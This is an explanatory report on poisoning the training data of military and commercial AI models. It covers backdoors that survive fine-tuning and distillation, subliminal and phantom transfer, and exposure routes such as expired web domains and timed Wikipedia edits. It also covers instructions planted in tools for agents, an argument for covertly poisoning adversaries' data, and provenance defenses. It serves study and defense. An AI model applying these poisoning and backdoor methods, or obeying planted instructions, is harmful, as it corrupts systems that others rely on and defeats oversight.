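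The improved attack that gives *BadDet+* its name hid 93% to 98% of marked signs from all four detectors. However, the attacker must control the training procedure as well as the data, so someone who can only edit a repository's images and labels could not carry it out.

The only results on military vehicles come from Liezenga and colleagues, who tested two detectors. Across nine patch sizes, the mean attack success rate at 30% poisoning was 22% for YOLOv3 and 23% for YOLOv10, and at 40% it was 43% for both. The detectors differed more on individual patches. For example, the smallest succeeded 23% of the time against YOLOv3 and 39% against YOLOv10. False labels seem to have caused most of the damage, so the averages suggest that mass mislabeling hurts different designs about equally, though a particular trigger may work much better on one design than on another.

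An attacker doesn't necessarily need a copy of the victim's model to choose effective poison. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), researchers used one Llama language model to select sets of poisoned examples, then tested them on nine other models. For two of the behaviors they wanted to plant, refusing requests and complying with them, the selected sets' advantage over randomly chosen ones was about the same across model families.

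### An accidental flaw in a military dataset

One defense dataset has already given many models the same fault without any attacker. In the MSTAR radar collection, the ground around each vehicle reveals its type. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews the evidence. One team trained a network on the background alone, and it still identified over 40% of the vehicles. Another team erased the background from a trained classifier's test images, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Erasing the vehicle instead lowered it to 27%, so the classifier depended almost as much on the ground as on the vehicle.

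Part of that fall may have occurred because pictures with erased backgrounds are unlike any in the classifier's training set. But several teams found the same bias using different methods, and the 2026 paper reproduced it with a modern network. This is worrying for a repository manager because the flawed models scored extremely well on MSTAR's own test pictures, which have the same flaw.

*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) tested three models that search and summarize program code. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, the models shared some "natural backdoors", ordinary patterns that cause wrong answers even though nobody planted them. The patterns were less effective on some model designs than on others.

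### Many models fine-tuned from one

Few programs train their models from scratch. Liezenga and colleagues note that military developers are adopting pretrained models because building without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. If a pretrained model has a backdoor, every program that fine-tunes it starts with that backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model.

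In an early experiment, *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) planted backdoors in VGGNet, an older image network, and fine-tuned it repeatedly from different random starting points. Most of the triggers still worked nearly 100% of the time.

Later experiments on language models gave more mixed results. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length. Fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, reduced the attack success rate to about 40%. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean original, so testing it only on that task would not have revealed the backdoor.

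Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor after each stage of training. After pretraining on the poisoned text, their models seldom ran the attacker's command because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The first stage of fine-tuning used only clean data, but it taught them the format, and the attack's success rate on the largest model rose to 92.0%. Two more clean stages barely changed that rate. A buyer who tested the pretrained model on delivery could have judged it safe, then made the backdoor work by training the model further on clean data.

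Model size also affected the attack's success. The largest model had 4 billion parameters. With the same share of poisoned text, the attack succeeded on 51.9% of prompts in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% in one with 0.6 billion, again counting the best of 32 attempts. The ResNet-18 in Lin and colleagues' experiment is far smaller than any of these and was easily poisoned, so the small models that drones carry can't be assumed to be resistant.

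Programs also share smaller parts. A "learned prompt" is a short set of numbers that adapts a large model to a task, and hospitals can share one much more easily than a whole model. *BAPLe++* (2026) tested backdoors in such prompts and found that how well they transfer between medical image models can depend on which model the attacker starts from. On chest and other radiology images, a backdoor made on MedCLIP remained almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, but one made on BioMedCLIP weakened considerably on MedCLIP.

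### Labels and data that a poisoned model makes

Software increasingly labels drone video, and developers also use one model to produce training data for another. Both practices might spread the effects of poisoning to datasets that the attacker never touched.

Ordinary poisoning rarely spreads through the answers a poisoned model generates. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned 2% of a language model's training data, had the model answer ordinary questions, and counted how many answers contained the attacker's content. The share never exceeded 0.45% for five standard backdoors, although most of them worked well in the poisoned model itself. The model produces the bad answer only when a question concerns the poisoned subject or includes the trigger, and few questions do. In four large comparisons of question sets with poisoned subjects, at most 0.24%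 of the questions were relevant. Liang and colleagues then built attacks meant to spread, which raised the share of contaminated answers to between roughly 20% and 80% in most tests.

The results for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", follow the same pattern. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues distilled six backdoored teachers using clean questions. The triggers worked on the teachers between 10% and 93% of the time but on the students less than 6% of the time. Backdoors that the researchers designed to survive distillation reached about 60% in the students. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that image classifiers also inherited a backdoor from their teacher through clean pictures.

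The poison in generated pictures can be visible. The *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) taught an image generator to insert a company's logo into its pictures without any trigger. A second generator fine-tuned on those pictures also produced logos, and the logo persisted better the more often the first generator had inserted it.

In "subliminal learning", a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. In the standard demonstration, a model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and another model trained on the numbers starts to favor cats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens most consistently when both models come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. If that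 is right, military programs could avoid this kind of contamination by changing how they fine-tune.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that crossed between unrelated models. A teacher model with a hidden preference for some person or institution wrote short answers to everyday questions, and the researchers removed every answer that hinted at the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers named the favorite far more often than students trained on clean answers. When the favorite was Ronald Reagan, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 6% on Gemma-4-12B. When it was Catholicism, the figures were 12% and 38%. Qwen was the most susceptible of three students to the Reagan preference and the least susceptible to the Catholicism preference, so no single number describes how susceptible a model is.

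The problem is probably worse for battlefield imagery than in the experiments on text, because an enemy can put the trigger in front of the drones. Suppose a labeling model has a backdoor that makes it label armored vehicles as trucks when they carry a certain marking, and 500 of 100,000 new frames show a marked vehicle. If the backdoor works 90% of the time, the model mislabels 450 frames in the same way, and every program that uses the frames receives the false labels. A team that checks a random 1,000 of the labels would find about four or five of the false ones and could easily take them for ordinary errors.

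Agents that collect their own training data come closest to this situation, because an outsider controls some of what they see. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) modeled an attacker with no access to the training data, who planted instructions in tools and web pages that a teacher agent visited. The agent followed them, and a student model trained on the record of its actions learned to do the same when a trigger appeared. In one test, 200 of the 4,000 recorded examples were poisoned.

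### What weakens the spread

Programs that share a repository rarely use it in the same way. These differences can protect some programs from poisoned data, but differences that look protective do not always help.

Programs that take random subsets of the same size will receive similar numbers of poisoned images. If ten programs each draw a random half of a large store that contains 250 poisoned images, each gets about 125, and almost all of them get between 109 and 141. If their models are also similar, the attack will tend to work on all of them or none. Selecting by subject creates larger differences, because a program that needs only ships will take none of the altered pictures of tanks.

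Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples. Adding clean data would weaken an attack like this, but it would hardly affect the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, which depended on the number of poisoned examples.

The effect of resizing is harder to judge. Many programs shrink pictures to fit small chips, which may erase a small trigger. In *BadDet+* the trigger was a tenth of the object's shorter side and had to be at least 4 pixels wide, so the researchers could only mark objects at least 40 pixels across. If a program halved the resolution, the trigger on the smallest marked objects would be 2 pixels wide, probably too small to learn reliably. The trigger would survive on nearby vehicles, and it would appear at the same reduced size in the finished model's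 live video.

Relabeling pictures by hand corrects the false labels that most of the image attacks above mainly rely on, but it does nothing against label-preserving poison. Rewriting text may not help either, since Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase every poisoned answer and the preference still transferred.

Retraining on clean data has given uneven protection, partly because researchers have usually tried small amounts. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned ResNet-18 on clean pictures equal to 1% of ImageNet, and the attack success rate fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points. *BadDet+* tested 50 and 100 clean pictures, or 2% and 4% of the traffic-sign training set. Afterward, most of the detectors that its stronger attack had taught to ignore marked signs still missed more than 40% of those signs. Long training on clean data, however, nearly eliminated some of Souly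 and colleagues' backdoors. A program with a few hundred trusted pictures should not assume that retraining on them will clean a model.

### Ten programs and a 2% chance of compromise

Suppose ten programs each train one model on their own data store rather than a shared one, and each store independently has a 2% chance of being poisoned during a given period. The expected number of poisoned models is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The chance that at least one is poisoned is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The chance that all ten are poisoned is 0.02^10, or about one in 100 quadrillion.

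If one store held all the data, with the same 2% chance of compromise, and the poison worked in every model, the expected number of failed models would still be 0.2. But all ten would fail together with probability 2%, and otherwise none would fail.

If the poison instead has an independent 50% chance of working in each model, the expected number of failed models halves to 0.1, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.02 × 0.5^10, or about one in 51,000. Imperfect poison would do less harm in separate stores too, so the halving is not a benefit of sharing.

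| Arrangement | Expected poisoned models | At least one | Five or more | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate stores | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| One store, poison always works | 0.2 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| One store, poison works half the time | 0.1 | 2% | 1.2% | 1 in 51,000 |

The column for five or more is a better guide than the last column, which makes partial transfer look like an almost complete remedy. Losing half of a country's detectors at once would be a disaster. Even if the poison fails in half of the models, the risk of that is still 1.2% with a shared store, compared with less than one in a million with separate stores.

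Neither kind of independence is realistic. Separate stores may use the same labeling contractor or the same public photographs. If a common supplier has a 0.5% chance of poisoning all ten stores, the probability that all ten fail is at least 0.5%, not one in 100 quadrillion. Models also resemble one another. Lin and colleagues' poison worked in both ResNets, but at the smallest dose it hardly worked in the transformer. If all ten programs chose the same design, the poison might work in all of them or in none. If each outcome had a 50% chance, the probability that all ten fail would be 1%, about 500 times higher than if the poison's chance of working in each model were independent.

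### One store or ten

The calculation assumed a 2% chance of compromise in both arrangements, and much of the debate about centralizing data is about whether that assumption is reasonable. A shared store is a more valuable target, so an intelligence service that would not spend a year getting an agent into one program's image archive might do so to reach ten programs. A larger store also usually has more contributors, any of whom could be an agent. If sharing raised the chance of compromise from 2% to 5%, the expected number of poisoned models would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

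Sharing can also improve security, because ten small programs are unlikely to each have a good security team. The operator of a single store can pay for full-time reviewers, keep old versions and check each contributor once. It can also send a correction to every user, provided it has recorded which program took what. CSET made a similar recommendation in the same summary where it warned of poison spreading. It wanted the most critical machine-learning resources evaluated for security and made available from a trusted source. This is consistent with its warning, which was about sharing resources that nobody has checked.

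The worse simultaneous failures are than scattered ones, the safer the shared store must be. If losing ten models at once is exactly ten times as bad as losing one, the two arrangements have the same expected harm when every store has a 2% chance of compromise. If it is 50 times as bad, perhaps because the detectors normally check one another, the shared store needs a chance of compromise below 0.4%, one-fifth that of each separate store. The Advana audit showed that centralizing data does not by itself provide this protection.

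Nobody has published the quantities that would settle this for a military repository, including the chance that someone alters it in a given year, how much that chance changes with the repository's size, and the share of weapon models that a given alteration would successfully poison. The public also doesn't know how many programs draw on each repository, how much their selections overlap, or how many started from the same pretrained model. A ministry could find out those last three from its own records without running experiments.

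Programs that share pictures can still gain some protection by using different model designs and testing on data from a separate source that the store's contributors cannot edit. This is somewhat less efficient, and a determined attacker can increase the amount of poisoned data until most designs fail, as Lin and colleagues found with a transformer. But Hershkovitz advises mission owners to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan for working under uncertainty, which is much easier if the models don't all fail at once.

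## Recorded cases of poisoned or exposed data

Few cases of poisoned training data have been recorded outside the laboratory. Many of the recorded cases involve only exposure, meaning that someone could have altered the data but nobody has shown that anyone did.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. MITRE labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise, which researchers carried out to test or demonstrate an attack. The recorded incident that most resembles a poisoned shared repository involves malicious software.

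### The VirusTotal samples

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see which antivirus products flag it. Security companies also collect files from it to improve their products. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), analysts at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had reached the site within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, code that was 74% to 98% similar, and the same compile time (when the source code was turned into a runnable program). The analysts concluded that someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite the code of one original file into many variants. Most of the variants would not run, but several vendors began classifying them as the same ransomware.

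The analysts observed the flood of files, the similarities between them and the vendors' labels. MITRE infers that the variants poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models to recognize this ransomware, but its account gives no references and no measurements of any model before and after the flood. Vendors could have labeled the variants as ransomware without any model having learned from them, because antivirus products also match known strings, which all the variants shared. MITRE lists the actor as unknown. The actor may have wanted to damage the vendors' models, but someone testing whether metame could hide ransomware from antivirus products would have left the same traces.

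The case still resembles a shared defense store in that many outsiders contribute files, many organizations learn from them, and each organization may assume that someone else has checked them. The resemblance is closest for stores that take in data from companies or allies, such as the Space Force's library of tracking data, and weaker for a collection that only cleared staff can edit. McAfee's analysts noticed the files because so many arrived at once. If the same person had spread the uploads over two years and varied the compile times, the analysts might have seen no unusual rise to investigate.

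Microsoft reported an earlier, better-documented incident. In March 2016, users of the 4chan forum coordinated to send abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Tay began producing similar abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Some of the abuse came from Tay's "repeat after me" command, but MITRE reports that Tay later used such language unprompted. Microsoft found out quickly because the attackers wanted an audience, whereas someone poisoning a weapon model would want to go unnoticed.

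### Expired web domains

The best measurements of exposure come from public datasets. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing and distributing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright problems. Users download the pictures from the original websites. Website owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired name can put different pictures at the old addresses.

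*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten such collections an attacker could take over this way. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. The table shows what $1,000 could have bought in five of the collections. The last column is the collection's size multiplied by the share for sale.

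| Collection | Images | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 could buy | Images that $1,000 could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
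| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 600 |

Older collections generally had more expired domains, but new ones were also exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also tested whether such an attack would work without control of the captions. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, and in a second test it made a safety filter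 flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. A buyer with $1,000 could have replaced about 200 times as many pictures as were replaced in either test.

The researchers then looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a collection. In CC-3M, they found only one domain whose pictures and owner had both changed since the collection's release, and its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every picture. In LAION-400M, more than 175 million pictures had changed, but the researchers found nothing that looked malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had poisoned either collection this way on a large scale by 2022. It does not cover attackers who broke into a working website or altered only a few pictures.

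### Timed edits

Many AI developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site produces twice a month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps a false edit if it copies the article before a volunteer corrects it. The copying software goes through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

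They combined these predictions with records of how long volunteers took to undo edits, and estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and wrote that Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

A military platform that copies data from source systems on a fixed schedule could have the same weakness. If someone changes a record shortly before the copy and restores it afterward, the platform keeps the false version while the source system looks correct. An auditor who compared the two would find a discrepancy but might take it for a failed transfer.

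### What the keepers of datasets have changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections about their findings. Six collections now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each picture that change if the picture changes at all. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program used for about three-quarters of the downloads they logged.

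This protection rejects many pictures that websites have merely resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 version of CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A developer who insists on exact matches would throw away 1.8 million pictures, almost all presumably harmless. Three large collections released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes.

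The researchers also recommended that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or delay each snapshot long enough for trusted moderators to correct it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem. Militaries can more easily avoid the problem with image datasets, because a ministry that owns its images can store the originals instead of a list of web addresses.

### Deliberately false data in public training sets

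Since 2025, researchers have confirmed that some people are deliberately feeding false data to AI developers. Opponents of AI have built tools that give web crawlers worthless pages. "Tarpits" trap a crawler in an endless series of linked pages of generated text, and a service called Poison Fountain supplies text and code that looks normal but contains deliberate errors.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for the output of three such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build training sets. They found 564 distinct documents, all from sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page had also entered FineWeb, a finished training set built from the archive.

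They also ran fresh output through the filters that developers use to clean training data. About two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of its code passed one public set of filters, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. The filters mostly check format, so they don't catch content that is well formed but wrong. The filters let through 16.4% of tarpit pages, but 91.9% after a trivial change in punctuation.

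The 564 documents in Common Crawl are mostly unrelated nonsense and errors, so it is misleading to compare them with the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger. Only one page from Common Crawl is known to have reached a finished training set, and Zhang and colleagues did not find a model that misbehaved because of it. Their study does confirm that hostile strangers can get data into a widely used archive without breaking into anything. It probably undercounts such data, since they could only trace sites that someone had disclosed.

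Website comments may be a larger route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text from fake comments would reach a training set. They broke the route into three steps:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments.
- On 71.9% of those pages, the planted comment survived when software extracted the page's text.
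- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final set, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated software. They only simulated the comments, so the estimate describes a possible attack rather than a recorded one. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they wouldn't work for this attack because crawlers don't capture their contents.

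### Exposed stores of models and training data

Outsiders have repeatedly accessed private stores of AI models or training data. In 2020, a misconfigured server let a researcher register an account with Clearview AI, which sells facial-recognition software to police. The researcher found credentials there that opened cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that someone with access to the training data could have made the software misidentify people, but the researcher did not attempt this.

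Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software registries that their owners had accidentally exposed to the internet. About 70% let outsiders write to them as well as read them, and the registries contained more than 1,000 different AI models. Anyone who found a model in a writable registry could have replaced it without poisoning its training data.

Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines, did not require users to log in, and attackers exploited this for at least seven months. Researchers at the security company Oligo found that credentials at risk of theft could have let the attackers replace companies' models. The attackers had the kind of access that poisoning requires, and the researchers found that some had used it to mine cryptocurrency.

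### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

No confirmed case of a poisoned military repository appears to be public. The best-known recent case of exposure in defense came to light in July 2025, when ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Department of Defense. The engineers passed instructions to Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, who logged in and entered the commands for them. According to ProPublica, many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

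Microsoft said it had followed the government's rules. Within days it announced that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. In August, Hegseth announced the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and would require an outside audit of the escort program.

ProPublica did not report that any engineer had altered data, and it isn't publicly known whether the systems held training data for military models. The case matters for poisoning because it shows how an organization can lose track of who has write access. A list of accounts would have contained only the cleared escorts, even though engineers in China decided what the escorts typed. An escort who can't judge a command, like a reviewer who can't tell a launcher from a truck, can confirm that someone followed the procedure but not that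 the result is safe.

### Arguments for poisoning an adversary's data

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI, starting in peacetime. He says that poisoning takes few resources, while finding and repairing the damage takes many. Poisoning could also help if the adversary kept using the damaged system, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may fall back on slower human judgment.

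Conti thinks recruiting an engineer inside the adversary's program would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the riskiest and hardest to arrange. Conti suggests inserting agents in places such as training-data repositories, laboratories and military contractors. Under American law, the operation would be a covert action, which requires the president's formal approval and notice to Congress.

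Conti raises the two main objections. Adversaries could do the same to the United States, which Conti considers particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. A poisoned weapon could also kill civilians, and the adversary might blame the United States for their deaths. To reduce the danger to civilians, Conti proposes planting backdoors that work only in clearly defined military situations. This may be difficult. In the Dutch experiment, the detectors also mislabeled vehicles that carried no patch, and an attacker who cannot test the finished model would not know how far such errors had spread.

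Conti was writing in a personal capacity as a graduate student, so the article is not evidence of American policy. Conti asserts that adversaries are developing poisoning attacks too, but gives no example of a state carrying one out. In November 2026, the policy researchers Probasco and Bresnick wrote that the growing use of AI to analyze large amounts of data had made corrupting data a possible military strategy. They pointed out that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI systems to support military decisions, so American systems are not the only potential targets.

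### Officials who fear it

Officials have worried about poisoning for several years. At a 2024 conference, Jennifer Swanson, then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, warned that an adversary might target the military's training data. She was more concerned about the "regular" AI that soldiers would use to make battlefield decisions than about chatbots, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*.

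Swanson also said, "I don't think our data is poisoned now", and at the same event asked, "How do you know that your data has not been poisoned?" The first remark is the closest statement to an official denial on the public record. It is some evidence that the Army had not discovered a case, because a person in that job would probably have heard of one. But it was an opinion about one service in 2024, and Swanson did not mention any search that supported it.

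A year later, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance for organizations that include defense contractors and the owners of national security systems. It warns about poisoned data from third parties, and about insiders and network intruders who alter data after an organization has taken it in. The agencies also expect the damage to spread to models built on a compromised one. They may know of classified cases, but they could have written the same guidance from academic research alone.

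### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

Neither side of a successful attack on a military repository would have much reason to disclose it. The attacker would want to keep using the poison, and the victim would not want other adversaries to learn that its weapons were unreliable. The victim might not even know about the attack, since the resulting flaws "may not be easily detectable", according to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*. A backdoor meant for a war could stay unused through years of peace. If it were triggered, investigators might blame the errors on bad weather or careless labeling.

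Few people have looked for poisoned data. Advana's auditors did not compare its records with the originals, and tests for poisoning miss some kinds of attack.

A lack of reported poisoning is weak evidence that a repository is clean if a poisoning would be unlikely to become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has poisoned a repository, and a 5% chance that any such poisoning would have become public. Hearing no reports lowers the analyst's estimate only to about 9.5%. If a poisoning would have become public 80% of the time, hearing no reports would lower the estimate to about 2.2%. The 5% figure seems closer to the truth for a classified image collection, and a higher one is reasonable for public datasets, which any researcher can inspect.

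The same reasoning doesn't show that secret poisoning is common. Attackers may have had better options. A spy who gets into a military repository can steal its contents and use them immediately, while a poisoner has to guess how developers will select and train on the data, and may never learn whether the attack worked. Fooling a finished model with camouflage or decoys is often easier, and attackers can test these methods in advance. Militaries have also only recently come to depend on models trained on large shared repositories, so until a few years ago attackers had less to gain from poisoning them.

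A ministry could learn more by checking its data than by waiting for a case to surface. It could compare a sample of stored images with the original recordings, as Carlini and colleagues compared web pictures with saved copies, and investigate every difference. Finding no unexplained changes would be much stronger evidence against tampering than the current lack of reported cases, but only for collections whose originals still exist and for changes made after recording.

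## How the origin and history of data are tracked

A ministry can check a stored image against its original only if it kept the original and can show that nobody has changed it. If the ministry finds a bad image, it also needs to know who supplied the image and which models were trained on it. The fullest public instructions for keeping such records are in the nonbinding data-security guidance that the NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025.

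### Hashes, signatures and the ledger

Suppose a sensor-data store receives a drone's picture of an armored vehicle. The store first computes the picture's hash, the kind of code that six public image collections now supply. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 32-byte code for a file of any size, and nobody has found a practical way to make a different file with the same code. Anyone can recompute the code a year later and compare the two to check whether the file has changed. The codes for all 5 million frames in Ukraine's Avengers collection would take up only 160 megabytes.

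A hash stored beside a picture does not stop a capable intruder, who can replace both. The agencies therefore also recommend signing the original data. The signer has a secret number called a private key and a matching public key that anyone may see. Software combines the picture's hash with the private key to make the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. An intruder who alters the picture can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the private key. A certificate authority, an organization that the users trust, confirms who owns the public key. The NSA and its partners recommend signature methods that would withstand attacks by quantum computers. This matters for images that a military keeps for decades, because anyone who worked out an old private key could forge records in its owner's name.

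Anyone who changes the data signs the new version. If a labeler corrects "truck" to "tank", the store keeps the old label, adds the new one and records the labeler's signature. The signature has to cover the label as well as the picture, because if the store signs only pictures, an attacker can change every label in the collection without changing any hash.

Software makes many of the changes, however. On Advana, notebooks can convert and copy records every night with nobody present to sign. The agencies do not explain how their rule applies to such jobs. A reasonable solution would be to give each job its own key and record which version of the code ran and who last edited it. Otherwise investigators will be able to trace a bad image only as far as an automated account.

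These entries go into an append-only ledger, a record that people can add to but not edit. One common design chains the entries together. If e_k is the kth entry and H is the hash function, the ledger stores the code

c_k = H(c_{k−1}, e_k),

so each code depends on everything before it. Changing entry 500 in a ledger of 10,000 changes codes 500 through 10,000, and the last code will no longer match a copy that someone made earlier. That outside copy is essential. An administrator who controls the whole ledger can't forge other people's signatures, but can drop an inconvenient entry and recompute all the later codes, leaving a chain that looks consistent. The agencies want to ensure that no single party can alter the data undetected. In practice, a second organization would have to hold the latest code or a full copy of the ledger.

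The agencies want every lasting change to the data, including resizing, cropping and flipping, stored as a new entry. Changes that exist only during a training run don't need one. This takes a lot of storage for video, because the store must keep each cropped copy as well as the original, and the agencies accept that owners may need to delete old material. The store can still keep a deleted picture's hash and add a signed entry for the deletion. Such entries would expose someone who quietly removed every picture of one type of launcher.

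Developers should verify the database's certificate each time they start a training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise them to abort the training and audit the whole database. This is probably the easiest instruction to ignore, because an expired certificate could also fail the check, and developers close to a deadline will be tempted to carry on.

### Recalling one contributor's data

Suppose a ministry runs a shared collection of labeled vehicle and ship images, and a reconnaissance unit is one of the contributors. Every few months a curator saves the collection as a numbered version and never changes that version again. Version 3 has 40,000 images, version 4 has 50,000 and version 5 has 60,000. For each version, the curator lists the hash and label of every image, computes the hash of the list and signs that hash. Altering one image or label would change the hash of the list.

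Five programs train models, and each records the dataset version it used, the images it selected and any existing model it started from. In October, investigators discover that since May 10 an intruder has been using a private key stolen from a member of the reconnaissance unit. They search the ledger for everything signed with the key since then and find 900 new images and 40 changed labels on other contributors' images. The curator froze version 3 before the theft. Version 4 contains 600 of the new images and all 40 label changes, and version 5 contains all the new images and label changes.

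| Model | Training data | Suspect items | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of version 3 | None | Keep |
| B | All of version 4 | 640 of 50,000 (1.3%) | Withdraw |
| C | The 5,000 thermal images in version 4 | 150 of 5,000 (3%) | Withdraw |
| D | The ship images in version 5 | None | Keep |
| E | Version 3, starting from model B | None directly, 640 through B | Withdraw |

The agencies also advise tracking the data used to train a model's ancestors. Model E, for example, may have inherited a backdoor from model B, even though all of E's own training images predate the theft.

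The search finds suspect items, which may not be poisoned, since the intruder could have submitted mostly ordinary pictures to avoid attention. But investigators have to examine 940 items instead of 60,000, and the ministry has to retrain three models instead of five. The curator can issue a version 6 that leaves out the suspect images and restores the 40 old labels, which the ledger still holds.

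The result depends on getting the date of the compromise right. If the intruder had stolen the key in January, before version 3, model A might be affected too. If the contributor had been a spy all along, investigators would have to go back to that person's first submission.

Now suppose the team behind model B kept no record. Investigators know that the team trained B in July, when version 4 was the latest, but it might have used an older copy saved on its own disk. If the team still has the training files, it can hash them and look for matches in the ledger. This fails if the team shrank the pictures to fit a small chip, because resizing changes the hash. The ministry must then either withdraw a model that may be sound or keep one that may have a backdoor. The ministry has the same problem with E, even though E's team kept perfect records, because nobody knows what data B was trained on.

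### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the data was signed with a particular private key and has not changed since. If the owner kept the key secret, the signature also identifies who submitted the data. The data may still have been wrong when it was signed, because the signer photographed a staged scene, chose the wrong label or lied.

| Point of alteration | Effect of hashing and signing |
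|---|---|
| The scene | None, because an honest crew signs an accurate picture of a misleading scene |
| The incoming feed | Exposes a forged frame only if the drone signs before transmitting |
| Pipeline code | Exposes the change if someone compares the output with the signed original |
| The label | Identifies the labeler but does not reveal the error |
| An administrator's account | Exposes the change if the administrator lacks other people's keys and another organization holds a copy of the ledger |

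If the repository signs frames as they arrive, a forged frame from a hijacked radio link gets a valid signature. Signing frames inside the drone prevents this, but each drone must then carry a private key, which an enemy might recover from the wreckage. A ministry could limit the damage by giving every drone its own key and canceling the key when the drone is lost. A country that flies thousands of drones and loses many of them would then have to manage a lot of keys.

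Signing cannot prevent a corrupt labeler from entering false labels, but it makes them easier to undo. If a labeler signs 250 false labels and a reviewer finds one, the reviewer can easily find the others by looking up entries signed in the same name. The risk of being traced may deter some insiders, but it will not deter an outsider with a stolen key.

Staged scenes are harder to trace because honest crews film and sign the footage. If a ministry learns that an enemy repainted vehicles in one district last spring, it needs to search its footage by place and date instead of by signer. A ministry that strips these details from its footage, as Ukraine does, can still run this search if it keeps them in a record that only investigators may open.

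The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed information attached to a picture or video about who made it and how it was edited. According to a description the agencies quote, these credentials do not, on their own, establish whether content is "true".

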